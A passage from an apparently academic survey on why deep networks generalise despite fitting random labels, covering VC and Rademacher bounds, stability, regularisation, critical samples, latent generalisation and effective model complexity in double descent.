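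The argument assumes that the theorem covers random labels. Classical bounds do because they hold for every distribution. A bound that holds only when labels depend on images in some regular way would not apply to random labels, so it could be small for real photographs without being false for random labels. A minor caveat is that a bound holding with probability 0.95 may fail on one sample in twenty, so a single random-label run could in principle be one of the failures.

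### The VC dimension of the reachable set

The same-bound argument does not say how large the VC dimension of the reachable set must be. To find out, take binary labels and $m$ fixed inputs. Let $R$ be the number of labellings of these inputs that reachable hypotheses produce, and let $d$ be the VC dimension of the reachable set. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives

$$R\le\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}.$$

Suppose that at least half of all labellings are reachable, so $R\ge 2^{m-1}$. The binomial coefficients for $i=0,\dots,m$ add up to $2^m$ and are symmetric, since $\binom{m}{i}=\binom{m}{m-i}$. If $d$ were less than $(m-1)/2$, the first $d+1$ coefficients and their mirror images would not overlap, and at least one coefficient in the middle would be left over. Twice the sum would then be less than $2^m$, and $R$ would be less than $2^{m-1}$, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore

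$$d\ge\frac{m-1}{2}.$$

With four inputs, the VC dimension must be at least 2. This agrees with the threshold rules, which have VC dimension 1 and produce only five of the sixteen labellings. With 50,000 inputs, the VC dimension must be at least 25,000.

A VC dimension that grows in proportion to the sample makes the VC bound useless. The growth function $\Pi(2m)$ of the reachable set is at least $R$, so the earlier limit on the probability of a gap above $\epsilon$ satisfies

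$$4\,\Pi(2m)\,e^{-m\epsilon^2/8}\ \ge\ 2\,e^{m(\ln 2-1/8)}$$

for every $\epsilon\le1$. The right-hand side is always greater than 1 and grows with the sample, so the limit never rules anything out.

Fitting one random labelling does not show that SGD can fit every labelling, since some others may be unusually hard for it. The experiments therefore do not establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that effective capacity is large enough to "shatter the training data", nor do they prove that even half of all labellings are reachable.

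However, the VC dimension is still large under much weaker assumptions. Suppose that only 1 per cent of labellings are reachable. If fewer were, a network would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of fitting one drawn at random. The sum in the lemma, divided by $2^m$, is the probability of at most $d$ heads in $m$ fair coin tosses. With 50,000 tosses, this probability is at least 0.01 only if $d$ is at least about 24,740, which is barely lower than before.

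Another difficulty is that VC dimension applies to two labels, while CIFAR-10 has ten. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the Natarajan dimension, which generalises VC dimension to several classes. Zhang and colleagues state that the same observations hold for related binary problems, and they expect a Rademacher complexity of about 1, but their tables cover only tasks with ten or 1,000 classes.

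Grouping the classes removes most of this difficulty. If five of the ten classes count as $+$ and the other five as $-$, random class labels become fair coin tosses between the two signs, and a network that fits every class label also fits every sign. The small Inception network therefore matched 50,000 random signs perfectly.

One set of signs is enough to estimate the Rademacher complexity closely. Changing one sign changes the best score by at most $2/m$, so by McDiarmid's inequality the best score for one random set of signs exceeds the average by more than 0.011 with probability at most 5 per cent. The score here was 1, so with 95 per cent confidence the Rademacher complexity of the grouped reachable set on these images is at least 0.989, which makes the bound based on it vacuous. This result applies to networks trained on ten classes. Training on two classes from the start is a different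 learning algorithm and may have a different reachable set.

### Uniform stability

Stability theory looks at how much an algorithm's output changes when one training example changes, instead of measuring a set of hypotheses. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call an algorithm $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if, for all datasets $S$ and $S'$ of the same size that differ in at most one example,

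$$\sup_z\ \mathbb E_{\mathcal A}\big[f(\mathcal A(S);z)-f(\mathcal A(S');z)\big]\le\epsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal A(S)$ is the hypothesis from a single run, $\mathbb E_{\mathcal A}$ averages over the algorithm's random choices, and $f(h;z)$ is the loss of $h$ on an example $z$, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. They prove that the expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm is at most $\epsilon$. Replacing a training example with another makes the original new to the algorithm. If the replacement hardly changes the loss on the original, the loss on training examples must be close to the loss on new ones.

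Hardt and colleagues show that for SGD on a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, $\epsilon$ is at most $2L^2/m$ times the sum of the learning rates, if the loss is smooth and the learning rates are small enough. The constant $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the parameters change. Networks generally have non-convex losses, and for these their results allow the number of steps to grow only slightly faster than the number of examples. Hardt and colleagues conclude that any model SGD trains in a reasonable amount of time has a small generalisation gap.

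The definition covers all datasets, including randomly labelled ones, so the same $\epsilon$ must hold for true and random labels. A network trained on a randomly labelled set that includes an example $z$ predicts $z$'s label correctly. If another example replaces $z$ before training, the network predicts that label correctly only about one time in ten. The expected loss on $z$ changes by about 0.90, so $\epsilon$ must be at least about 0.90 and the bound is vacuous for true labels as well.

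The theorem remains correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that its non-convex version applies only when training makes a few passes through the data, and their networks were trained for many. Fitting random labels also took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true labels, so a limit on training time would have to be set quite precisely to allow fitting true labels but prevent fitting random ones.

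Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced the worst case over datasets with an average over data from the actual distribution. This on-average stability compares the loss on an example $z$ when it is new with the loss when it is in the training set. The average difference is essentially the generalisation gap, so it can be large for random labels and small for true ones. The difficulty is to bound it without measuring the gap. Kuzborskij and Lampert bounded it for SGD partly in terms of the loss and its curvature at the initial parameters. But their analysis covers at most one pass through the training data, whereas networks need many passes to fit random labels.

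### What regularisation changes

Regularisation might have kept the networks from fitting noise, so Zhang and colleagues trained them with and without it. On true labels, random cropping and weight decay together raised the test accuracy of the small Inception network from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where data augmentation, dropout and weight decay raised accuracy from 59.80 to 77.84 per cent, and augmentation alone raised it to 72.95 per cent. But 59.80 per cent is already far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing, so the network did not need regularisation to generalise.

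Most of the regularised networks could still fit random labels. With default weight decay, the small Inception network and the three-layer MLP reached 100 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the one-layer MLP reached 99.21 per cent. Inception also exceeded 99 per cent with random cropping, or with random flips and rotations, though these runs needed more epochs and a different decay setting. On ImageNet, weight decay lowered training accuracy on random labels from 95.20 to 87.81 per cent. With both weight decay and dropout, the accuracy was 91.18 per cent.

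AlexNet was the exception. It reached 99.82 per cent training accuracy on random labels without weight decay, but failed to converge with it. Weight decay did not change the architecture or its representational capacity, so the number of random labels that training can fit depends on the whole training procedure.

The same-bound argument does not apply to AlexNet with weight decay, because the network did not fit random labels perfectly and so did not force the bound up. Yet without random cropping, weight decay narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy on true labels by only 1.3 percentage points. Training accuracy was 100 per cent either way, and test accuracy was 77.36 per cent with weight decay and 76.07 per cent without.

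*Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) reports a similar failure to fit random labels for self-adaptive training, a method that shifts the training labels towards the network's own predictions during training. It suggests that the method's Rademacher complexity may be low, which would give a useful bound. However, failure to fit random labels is weaker evidence than success. Training on some other dataset might still produce a hypothesis that matches those labels, and that hypothesis would count towards the Rademacher complexity of the set of reachable hypotheses.

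A more recent method measures smaller effects of regularisation. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, add an extra output layer to a network that is learning true labels. They train only this layer to predict a fixed random label for each image from the features the rest of the network has learned. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (which makes the target labels less certain) each lowered the accuracy on random labels.

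Becker and colleagues interpret the extra layer's accuracy on random labels as an estimate of Rademacher complexity. But Rademacher complexity does not depend on the true labels, while this accuracy can, because the layer uses features learned from them. They also penalised the network whenever the extra layer predicted random labels correctly, which could reduce the layer's accuracy to chance. Making random labels harder to fit in this way did not reliably improve generalisation. On ImageNet, the best penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5 per cent, but on CIFAR-100, even small penalties lowered test accuracy and left training accuracy unchanged.

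### How far the argument reaches

Only the labels differed between the two runs, so any explanation of the difference in their generalisation gaps must involve the labels or something that depends on them. The architecture, the optimiser and the number of examples cannot explain the difference without the labels, even together.

Architecture clearly affects generalisation on real photographs, so it can still be part of an explanation. The small Inception network and the three-layer MLP both fitted random labels perfectly, but on true labels their gaps between training and test accuracy were 14 and 48 percentage points respectively. A plausible reason for Inception's smaller gap is that its convolutional filters suit the regularities in photographs, which random labels do not follow.

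The problem also arises with kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new input and each training input. Without regularisation, these methods can fit any labels by solving a system of linear equations. Zhang and colleagues fitted the labels of the handwritten digits in MNIST this way and obtained a test error of only 1.2 per cent.

The random-label experiments do not contradict statistical learning theory. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, an algorithm can do well on a particular distribution without a guarantee that covers every distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes from the experiments that bounds based only on the architecture are too weak, and that informative bounds must also use properties such as margins, norms or the geometry of the data.

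A margin is the amount by which a network's score for the correct class exceeds its highest score for any other class. It depends on the trained parameters, which differ between the two runs, so the same-bound argument does not rule out bounds that use it. The same is true of PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on how far training moves a probability distribution over networks from one chosen in advance. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) calculates a separate PAC-Bayes bound for random labels. To explain the results on CIFAR-10, such a bound would have to be at least 0.90 for random labels and much closer to 0.14 for true ones.

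## How training differs on real and random data

Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks on the same images with the same optimiser, using either true or random labels, and training error fell almost to zero in both cases. Arpit and colleagues trained networks on real data and on noise, and compared them during and after training to find out whether they reached low error in the same way. The claim that the training data help to determine how much a network memorises comes from these comparisons.

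"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" does not define memorisation formally. Intuitively, a learner memorises if it fits each example without using patterns that the examples share. The paper's standard example is nearest-neighbour classification, which stores the training set. Its working definition for the experiments is the behaviour of networks trained on noise. Random-label data pair real images with random labels, while random-input data replace the images with Gaussian noise.

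This definition makes memorisation easy to produce in the laboratory, but under it, any difference between training on real data and on noise counts as evidence that networks do not simply memorise real data, even if the difference has another cause. A network that fits random labels may also use some shared patterns, in which case its behaviour is not memorisation in the intuitive sense.

Most of the experiments used either an MLP on MNIST or a small convolutional network, similar to AlexNet, on CIFAR-10. The MLP had two hidden layers of 4,096 units and was trained with SGD for 1,000 epochs.

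### Easy and hard examples

A learner that stores examples one by one should find them all about equally hard, while one that uses shared patterns should find typical examples easier than unusual ones. To test this, Arpit and colleagues trained an MLP 100 times for one epoch each, with new initial weights and a new order of examples every time. They recorded how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples.

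Some examples will be classified correctly in more runs than others by chance, even if all are equally hard. If every example had a 50 per cent chance of being classified correctly in each of 100 runs, the number of correct runs would have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so about 95 per cent of examples would score between 40 and 60. The scores on random inputs closely matched a binomial calculation of this kind, which suggests that those inputs were all equally hard. The scores on real data varied far more. After one epoch, the networks consistently got many examples right and others wrong.

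With random labels on real images, the scores varied less than on real data but more than chance would explain. Arpit and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks were still using some shared patterns, and the first-layer filters of a convolutional network trained on random labels supported this interpretation.

Attri and Guth's networks disagreed with one another on new images, which is further evidence that memorising networks do not work like nearest-neighbour classifiers. Nearest-neighbour classifiers would have agreed if they shared a measure of distance. Attri and Guth compared this disagreement with that of 20 equally confident networks whose preferred classes were picked independently at random. Networks trained on random pixels disagreed about as much as this reference, while networks trained on random labels disagreed somewhat less. The difference is consistent with the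 2017 finding that real images have some common influence even when their labels are meaningless, though Attri and Guth offer the reference as a description, not a statistical test.

### The influence of single examples

The second experiment measured how strongly the loss depends on each training example. Let $\mathcal L_t$ be the average loss after $t$ SGD updates and let $x$ be an example from earlier in training. Its sensitivity at that point is

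$$g_x^t=\left\lVert\frac{\partial\mathcal L_t}{\partial x}\right\rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel of $x$. A small change to $x$ would have altered the update made on it, and therefore every later update and the later loss. To calculate this effect, Arpit and colleagues differentiated back through the whole sequence of updates. The loss-sensitivity $\bar g_x$ is the average of $g_x^t$ over training.

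They summarised the spread of $\bar g_x$ across examples with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all values are equal and approaches 1 if one example has nearly all the total. For four examples with sensitivities 0, 0, 0 and 4, it is 0.75.

The test used 1,000 MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, and a network with two layers of 16 units each. With real digits, only a few examples had high sensitivity, so the Gini coefficient was high. With random inputs, nearly every example had high sensitivity. The difference remained when Arpit and colleagues gave each example its own class, so that the network had to identify every example individually. They also measured how much the loss on one class depended on training examples from another. This influence was more widespread for real digits, which suggests that the classes share patterns.

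The comparison used real digits and random inputs, so the images differed. Rademacher complexity already depends on the inputs, so this difference does not show that a capacity measure must also depend on the labels. The evidence from random labels bears more directly on that question.

### Time needed to fit the data

Arpit and colleagues next counted the epochs a network needed to reach 100 per cent training accuracy. They varied the number of hidden units with the number of examples fixed at 50,000, then varied the number of examples with the network fixed at 4,096 units per layer. In both experiments they replaced some fraction of the images with Gaussian noise.

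Adding units shortened training up to a point, which was reached with fewer units on real data than on noisy data. Adding examples lengthened training, much more so when the data contained noise. Arpit and colleagues reasoned that a new real example partly repeats information in earlier examples, whereas a new noise example is one more item to store.

Width also affected accuracy on validation data, which are real examples kept out of training. On MNIST, networks trained on partly noisy data needed more units to reach their best validation accuracy than networks trained on clean data. The same held for noisy inputs on CIFAR-10, but not for noisy labels. Arpit and colleagues suggested that spare capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real examples. Classical theory would instead suggest limiting capacity when the data are noisy, so that the learner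 can pick up only the most regular patterns.

Attri and Guth found a different relation between training time and dataset size. They trained a convolutional network on subsets of CIFAR-10 ranging from 3,125 to 50,000 images and recorded the epoch at which training accuracy first reached 95 per cent. An epoch presents each image once, so this is also the number of presentations per image. The number fell as the dataset grew, roughly following

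$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac bn,$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $a$ is the value that the curve approaches for very large datasets. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 for true labels, random labels and random pixels alike. Taking $b$ as 75,000 gives these approximate values:

| Training data | $a$ | Presentations per image, 3,125 images | Presentations per image, 50,000 images |
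|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

The total number of updates still rises with the size of the dataset. With batches of 108 images, an epoch contains 29 updates for the smallest subset and 463 for the full dataset, so fitting random labels takes about 1,700 and 16,800 updates respectively. The full dataset has sixteen times as many images but needs only about ten times as many updates. Learning some random labels seems to make it easier to learn others, even though the labels have nothing in common.

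In Attri and Guth's fits, the part of the training time that depends on dataset size was almost the same for real and random data, and only the constant $a$ differed. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 reasoning. The two studies used different networks and accuracy thresholds, and the 2017 study replaced only some of the images with noise, so it is not clear which of these differences explains the conflict.

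The training procedure matters too. When Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate in proportion to dataset size, networks still memorised random labels in fewer presentations when the dataset was larger. But with random pixels, the networks did not completely memorise any of the three largest datasets within 100 epochs. Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once and do not know what mechanism produces the effect.

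### Critical samples

The remaining question about real and random data is whether training ends with different kinds of hypotheses. Arpit and colleagues measured the complexity of a hypothesis by how often its decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes, pass close to real images. Let $f_i(x)$ be the network's score for class $i$ on image $x$. The image is a critical sample if there is another point $\hat x$ such that

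$$\arg\max_i f_i(x)\neq\arg\max_j f_j(\hat x)\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_\infty\le r.$$

In words, the predicted class changes somewhere within a small box around $x$, inside which no pixel differs from its original value by more than $r$. Arpit and colleagues set $r=0.3$ on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice. The true label plays no part in the definition. The critical sample ratio (CSR) of a set $V$ of images is the proportion that are critical:

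$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac{\text{number of critical samples in }V}{|V|}.$$

If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $r=0.01$, a threshold rule with its cut-off at 0.5 has a CSR of 2 per cent, because only inputs between 0.49 and 0.51 are within $r$ of the cut-off. A rule whose output changes at ten well-separated points has a CSR of 20 per cent.

Checking every point in a box around an image is impossible, so Arpit and colleagues searched the box with a procedure called Langevin adversarial sample search. Starting from $x$, each step moves every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of the gradient of a class score, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, which helps the search leave points where the gradient is zero. If a pixel has moved more than $r$ from its original value, the procedure moves it back to the edge of the box. The search stops when the predicted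 class changes or after a maximum number of steps. It may miss a point where the class changes, so the measured CSR is a lower bound on the true one.

On CIFAR-10 validation images, the CSR was much higher for networks trained on random inputs or random labels than for networks trained on real data. In all three cases it rose during training and then levelled off. When Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the training data with noise, the CSR was higher for larger shares of noise, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

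A high CSR does not always mean a complicated hypothesis. If all the inputs in the example lay between 0.49 and 0.51, a single threshold at 0.5 would have a CSR of 100 per cent. Using the same validation images makes the comparisons more convincing, but the CSR still measures how close the decision boundaries are to those images, not how many hypotheses the algorithm could have returned.

Other measures also differ between networks trained on real and random labels, though not always in the same direction. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) compares MLPs that fitted over 99 per cent of MNIST training labels, either true or shuffled. It examines the eigenvalues associated with the input layer's weights, which describe how strongly the layer acts in different directions. With true labels, 6.4 per cent of the eigenvalues lay outside the range expected of a random matrix, compared with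 76 per cent for shuffled labels. The gap remained when the networks had the same training loss, so longer training does not account for it.

Effective rank measures how evenly a layer spreads its effect over the available directions. For the same layer, it was lower with shuffled labels. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports the opposite for inner layers, where rank is low after training on true labels and much higher after training on random ones. The two results do not conflict, since they concern different layers, but low rank alone is not a reliable sign that a network generalises.

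### Patterns before noise

The best-known result of the 2017 study came from training networks on data in which only some of the labels were random. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the network fitted the remaining labels. The critical sample ratio (CSR) rose sharply during this decline. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and only then fit the noise with a more complex hypothesis.

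In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) redrew each MNIST label at random with probability 0.8. This changed about 72 per cent of the labels, since a redrawn label can match the original by chance. The test accuracy of an MLP trained on these data peaked above 90 per cent, then fell to 34 per cent by the end of training.

They then tested whether the later fitting had destroyed what the network learned earlier. They built a probe, a simple classifier that uses the outputs of one hidden layer instead of the network's own prediction. For each class, they took the training images with that label, using the same corrupted labels as the network, and found the subspace that contains 99 per cent of the variation in the layer's outputs. The probe assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the layer's output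 for that image.

On MNIST with 80 per cent corruption, the probe's test accuracy was over 80 per cent and the network's was 34 per cent. For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the probe scored about 75 per cent and the network about 25 per cent. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, each at four levels of corruption, the probe beat the network on at least one layer in every case but one. Ketha and Ramaswamy call this hidden ability latent generalisation.

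Part of the effect may have little to do with what the network learned. After 80 per cent corruption, about 28 per cent of the images with a given label still belong to that class, while each of the nine other classes supplies about 8 per cent. Because the correct class is the largest group, a probe that summarises all the images sharing a label can recover it, much as a majority vote among many neighbours resists noise.

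Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, also tested the probe on untrained networks with random weights. Its accuracy was well above chance, and for the MLP on MNIST with 80 per cent corruption, it was higher on the untrained network than on the trained one. At lower corruption, accuracy was consistently higher on the trained networks, so training added useful information in those cases.

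The 2026 study tracked the test accuracy of probes and networks through training. In most cases, the two rose together to an early peak. The network's accuracy then fell considerably, while the probe's usually fell less and settled at a higher level. This agrees with the order Arpit and colleagues described, but it suggests that the patterns remain in the hidden layers after the network's predictions have stopped reflecting them.

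The performance of a logistic regression probe, which adjusts its weights to fit the corrupted labels, mostly declined along with the network's. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that trying to fit those labels is what harms generalisation.

They also made the network use the retained patterns by designing a second probe that represents each class by a single direction, then putting those directions into the weights of the network's final layer. In most cases, this raised test accuracy without further training. The main exception was ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, whose late layers held no more usable information than its own predictions. For several of the edited networks, training accuracy fell to roughly the proportion of labels that were correct, so the edit had recovered the pattern but lost most of the memorised incorrect labels.

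### Slowing the fit to random labels

Zhang and colleagues found that most of their regularised networks could still fit random labels. Arpit and colleagues tested a wider range of regularisers and strengths on CIFAR-10. They used weight decay, dropout on hidden units or inputs, Gaussian noise on hidden units or inputs, and dropout combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on images slightly altered to change its prediction. For every method and strength, they trained one network on real labels and another on random labels.

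They then compared training accuracy on random labels with validation accuracy on real ones. A good regulariser for this purpose would lower training accuracy on the random labels and leave validation accuracy unchanged. Dropout did this best, especially when combined with adversarial training. At suitable strengths, it greatly slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

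This result qualifies Zhang and colleagues' view of explicit regularisation but does not overturn it. Unregularised networks also generalise, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. The test shows that fitting random labels and learning from real ones are partly separable, and that the choice of regulariser affects one more than the other.

The result also makes the case against measures that ignore the data weaker for heavily regularised networks than for unregularised ones. If a network reaches accuracy $q$ on random labels from ten classes, the same-bound argument shows only that a dataset-independent bound must be at least about $q-0.1$. If dropout held $q$ down to 0.3, for example, this minimum would fall from 0.90 to 0.20. Failure to fit random labels does not prove that a bound this small exists.

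### What the comparison says about capacity

Arpit and colleagues concluded that dataset-independent notions of effective capacity are unlikely to explain generalisation, because the training data also influence how much a network memorises. For unregularised networks, the random-label runs alone show that such notions give vacuous bounds. The 2017 experiments also showed that the same algorithm returns simpler hypotheses when the data contain patterns. The combined learner in the four-point example does the same on threshold data.

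The evidence for this description comes from two small image datasets and a few types of network. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) extends it somewhat by tracking how widely the gradients of a network's last layer spread over different directions. The spread grows while the network fits corrupted labels and shrinks once it has fitted them. The same pattern appeared with labelling mistakes made by people, and in a Vision Transformer, whose architecture is very different from those of the 2017 networks. The pattern is therefore not limited to artificial noise or convolutional networks, though all the networks tested were image classifiers.

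The 2017 experiments do not show which property of the data matters, because randomising every label removes all relations between images and labels at once. Real labels might be easier to fit because similar images usually share a label, because a few features are enough to separate the classes, or because many examples are nearly redundant. Each of these would produce easy examples and fewer critical samples. Arpit and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear why networks that can fit noise find solutions that generalise, but suspected that the networks' layered structure plays a part.

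### Learning a rule and its exceptions

A simple mathematical model can show exactly how one property of the data, the proportion of random labels, affects learning. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study $n$ random Gaussian input vectors with $d$ coordinates. Each input $x$ gets its label from a coin toss with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise from a fixed rule, $y=\operatorname{sign}(w_\star\cdot x)$, where $w_\star$ is a vector that the learner does not know. The random labels stand for facts that no rule predicts, such as the capital of a country. The learner does not know which labels are random.

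Farné and colleagues measure two errors. The generalisation error is the probability that the trained model breaks the rule on a new input. The memorisation error is the proportion of randomly labelled training examples for which the model does not reproduce the random label. Unlike most researchers who study noisy labels, they count recall of the random labels as a success, so a good learner must keep both errors low.

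A linear model cannot do this. It predicts with a single vector of weights, and the better that vector matches $w_\star$, the worse it fits labels that have nothing to do with $w_\star$. Kernel methods can do better. The kernels in the model depend only on the normalised inner product $\rho=x\cdot x'/d$ of two inputs, which is close to 0 for two different inputs and close to 1 for an input and itself. When $n$ and $d$ are both large, only two properties of the kernel $K$ affect the errors:

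$$\mu_1^2=K'(0),\qquad \mu_\star^2=K(1)-K(0)-K'(0).$$

The kernel's linear part learns the rule, and its strength determines how much a label affects predictions for other inputs. The kernel also gives each input an extra similarity to itself, which allows the model to store a label at that input with almost no effect on predictions for the others.

For kernel regression with squared error, Farné and colleagues calculate which penalty on the weights minimises the generalisation error. It depends on a number $c$ that grows with the proportion of random labels:

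$$c=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1.$$

The best penalty is $c\mu_1^2-\mu_\star^2$ when this is positive, and practically zero otherwise. With 10 per cent random labels, $c$ is about 0.94. If $\mu_\star^2$ is less than $0.94\mu_1^2$, the best penalty is positive, and the model reaches the lowest generalisation error this method allows but forgets some of the facts. If $\mu_\star^2$ is greater than $0.94\mu_1^2$, the best penalty is practically zero, and the model recalls every fact but has a higher generalisation error. If $\mu_\star^2$ equals $0.94\mu_1^2$, the model recalls every fact and also reaches the lowest generalisation error.

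With 10 per cent random labels and two rule-labelled examples per coordinate, this lowest error is 20.84 per cent, while the best possible error for any method is 20.08 per cent. A linear model with the right penalty also achieves 20.84 per cent, but without storing the facts.

This supports the 2017 suggestion that a network with spare capacity can fit noise without disturbing what it learns from real examples. It also separates two effects of noisy data in experiments. A higher proportion of random labels makes the rule harder to learn, even for the best possible method, because fewer labels carry information about it. Fitting the random labels, however, may add nothing to the error if the kernel is suitable. The suitable kernel depends on the data. With 20 per cent random labels, $\mu_\star^2$ must be about $1.45\mu_1^2$ instead of $0.94\mu_1^2$.

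The model does not fully explain efficient learning, because kernel regression improves more slowly with data than the best possible method. With a fixed proportion of random labels, its error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n/d}$, whereas the best possible error falls in proportion to $1/(n/d)$. Four times as much data therefore halves the error of kernel regression but cuts the best possible error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues do not know whether a network that also learns its own features could match the faster rate while memorising the facts.

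Researchers tested learned features on real images using a version of CIFAR-10 in which cats had the label $+1$, dogs had $-1$, and each automobile had a random label. The training set contained 6,144 images, including 1,228 automobiles. They trained convolutional networks with two and four layers, froze everything except the final linear step, and refitted that step with many different penalties.

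When the features came from an untrained two-layer network, the penalty that gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs made the model forget a substantial fraction of the automobile labels. Training the two-layer network reduced this conflict but did not remove it. With the four-layer network, the final step that was best for cats and dogs also let the model recall all 1,228 random labels. In Ketha and Ramaswamy's edited networks, by contrast, recovering the pattern reduced recall of the memorised labels.

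The difference may be partly due to which images had random labels. Automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network can store their labels in a region of its features that the rule does not use. Ketha and Ramaswamy, like Arpit and colleagues, spread their random labels over every class, so a network had to give wrong labels to images that closely resembled correctly labelled ones.

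## Counting the samples a training procedure can fit

Effective model complexity (EMC), the number of samples that a training procedure can fit, is easier to measure than the set of hypotheses it can reach. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) defined it in *Deep Double Descent* as

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\epsilon}(\mathcal A)=\max\{\,n:\ \mathbb E_{S\sim D^n}[L_S(\mathcal A(S))]\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

Here $S$ is a sample of $n$ examples, $\mathcal A(S)$ is the hypothesis from one training run, and $\epsilon$ is the largest average training error that counts as near zero. Nakkiran and colleagues used $\epsilon=0.1$ but had no principled way to choose that value.

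If inputs are drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 and the true labels follow a threshold, the threshold learner from the four-point example fits every sample, so its EMC is infinite. If coin tosses decide the labels, it can still fit any single example. With two examples, it fails when the smaller input has a plus and the larger a minus. This happens a quarter of the time, and the learner then gets one of the two labels wrong, so the average training error is 1/8. With three examples the average is 1/6, and it rises towards 1/2 as the sample grows. The EMC on random labels is therefore 1 if $\epsilon=0.1$ and 2 if $\epsilon=0.15$.

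The threshold learner's effective capacity, $\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)$, is the same set of hypotheses in both cases. EMC also differs from effective capacity because it counts only fits to the algorithm's own training data. A learner that memorises the opposite of every training label can reach all labellings of any inputs, as a lookup table can, but its training error is always 100 per cent, so its EMC is zero.

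EMC measured on random binary labels gives a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of the reachable set. A hypothesis with training error $e$ has correlation $1-2e$ with the random signs, and the best reachable hypothesis has at least as high a correlation as the one that training returns. If the average training error on $n$ randomly labelled examples is at most $\epsilon$, the Rademacher complexity of the reachable set, averaged over samples of $n$ inputs, is therefore at least $1-2\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.1$ this is 0.8, which makes the Rademacher generalisation bound vacuous. A high EMC on true labels does not imply a high Rademacher complexity, since a network may fit those labels by learning a rule.

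### The peak in test error

Nakkiran and colleagues introduced EMC to explain double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Mikhail Belkin and co-authors had named the pattern in 2018 and placed the peak in test error at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed that the peak depends on EMC instead of size. Under their hypothesis, any change to the training procedure that raises its EMC should lower test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may raise test error when the two numbers are close. The hypothesis is informal because they could not specify how close the numbers must be.

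In their main experiment, they trained ResNet18 convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. The four blocks of each network had $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ filters, with $k$ ranging up to the standard value of 64. Each training image had a 15 per cent chance of receiving a wrong label, chosen at random and kept throughout training. They trained every network for 4,000 epochs on randomly cropped and flipped images, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, and averaged the results over five runs. As width increased, test error first fell, then rose to a peak near the width at which training error approached zero, and then fell again.

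The peak was strongest with noisy labels. With clean CIFAR-10 labels it flattened into a plateau, although ResNets on CIFAR-100 had a peak even without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that noise matters only because it makes the data harder for the model to represent.

Adding label noise, using data augmentation and adding training examples all make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak in test error towards wider networks. Rademacher complexity and VC dimension cannot predict the shift that label noise causes. They also cannot predict the effect of training time when they are computed for every function a model can express. In a single run of a sufficiently wide ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise, test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting the data, and fell again with further training.

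Training on more data can make a model perform worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers to translate German into English and found that, at some model sizes, networks trained on 18,000 samples had a higher test loss than networks trained on 4,000. Networks of those sizes could easily fit 4,000 samples, but 18,000 was close to the most they could fit.

Their explanation is that a model at the threshold has essentially only one way to fit the data, and fitting a few noisy labels badly distorts its predictions on other inputs. A larger model has many ways to fit the data, and SGD finds one that fits the noisy labels with little effect on other predictions. Theorists have justified this for linear models, but for deep networks it remains an intuition. The experiments also located the threshold from training error at a given sample size, without computing EMC. They establish that test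 error tends to peak where training error first comes close to zero.

### Disputes about double descent

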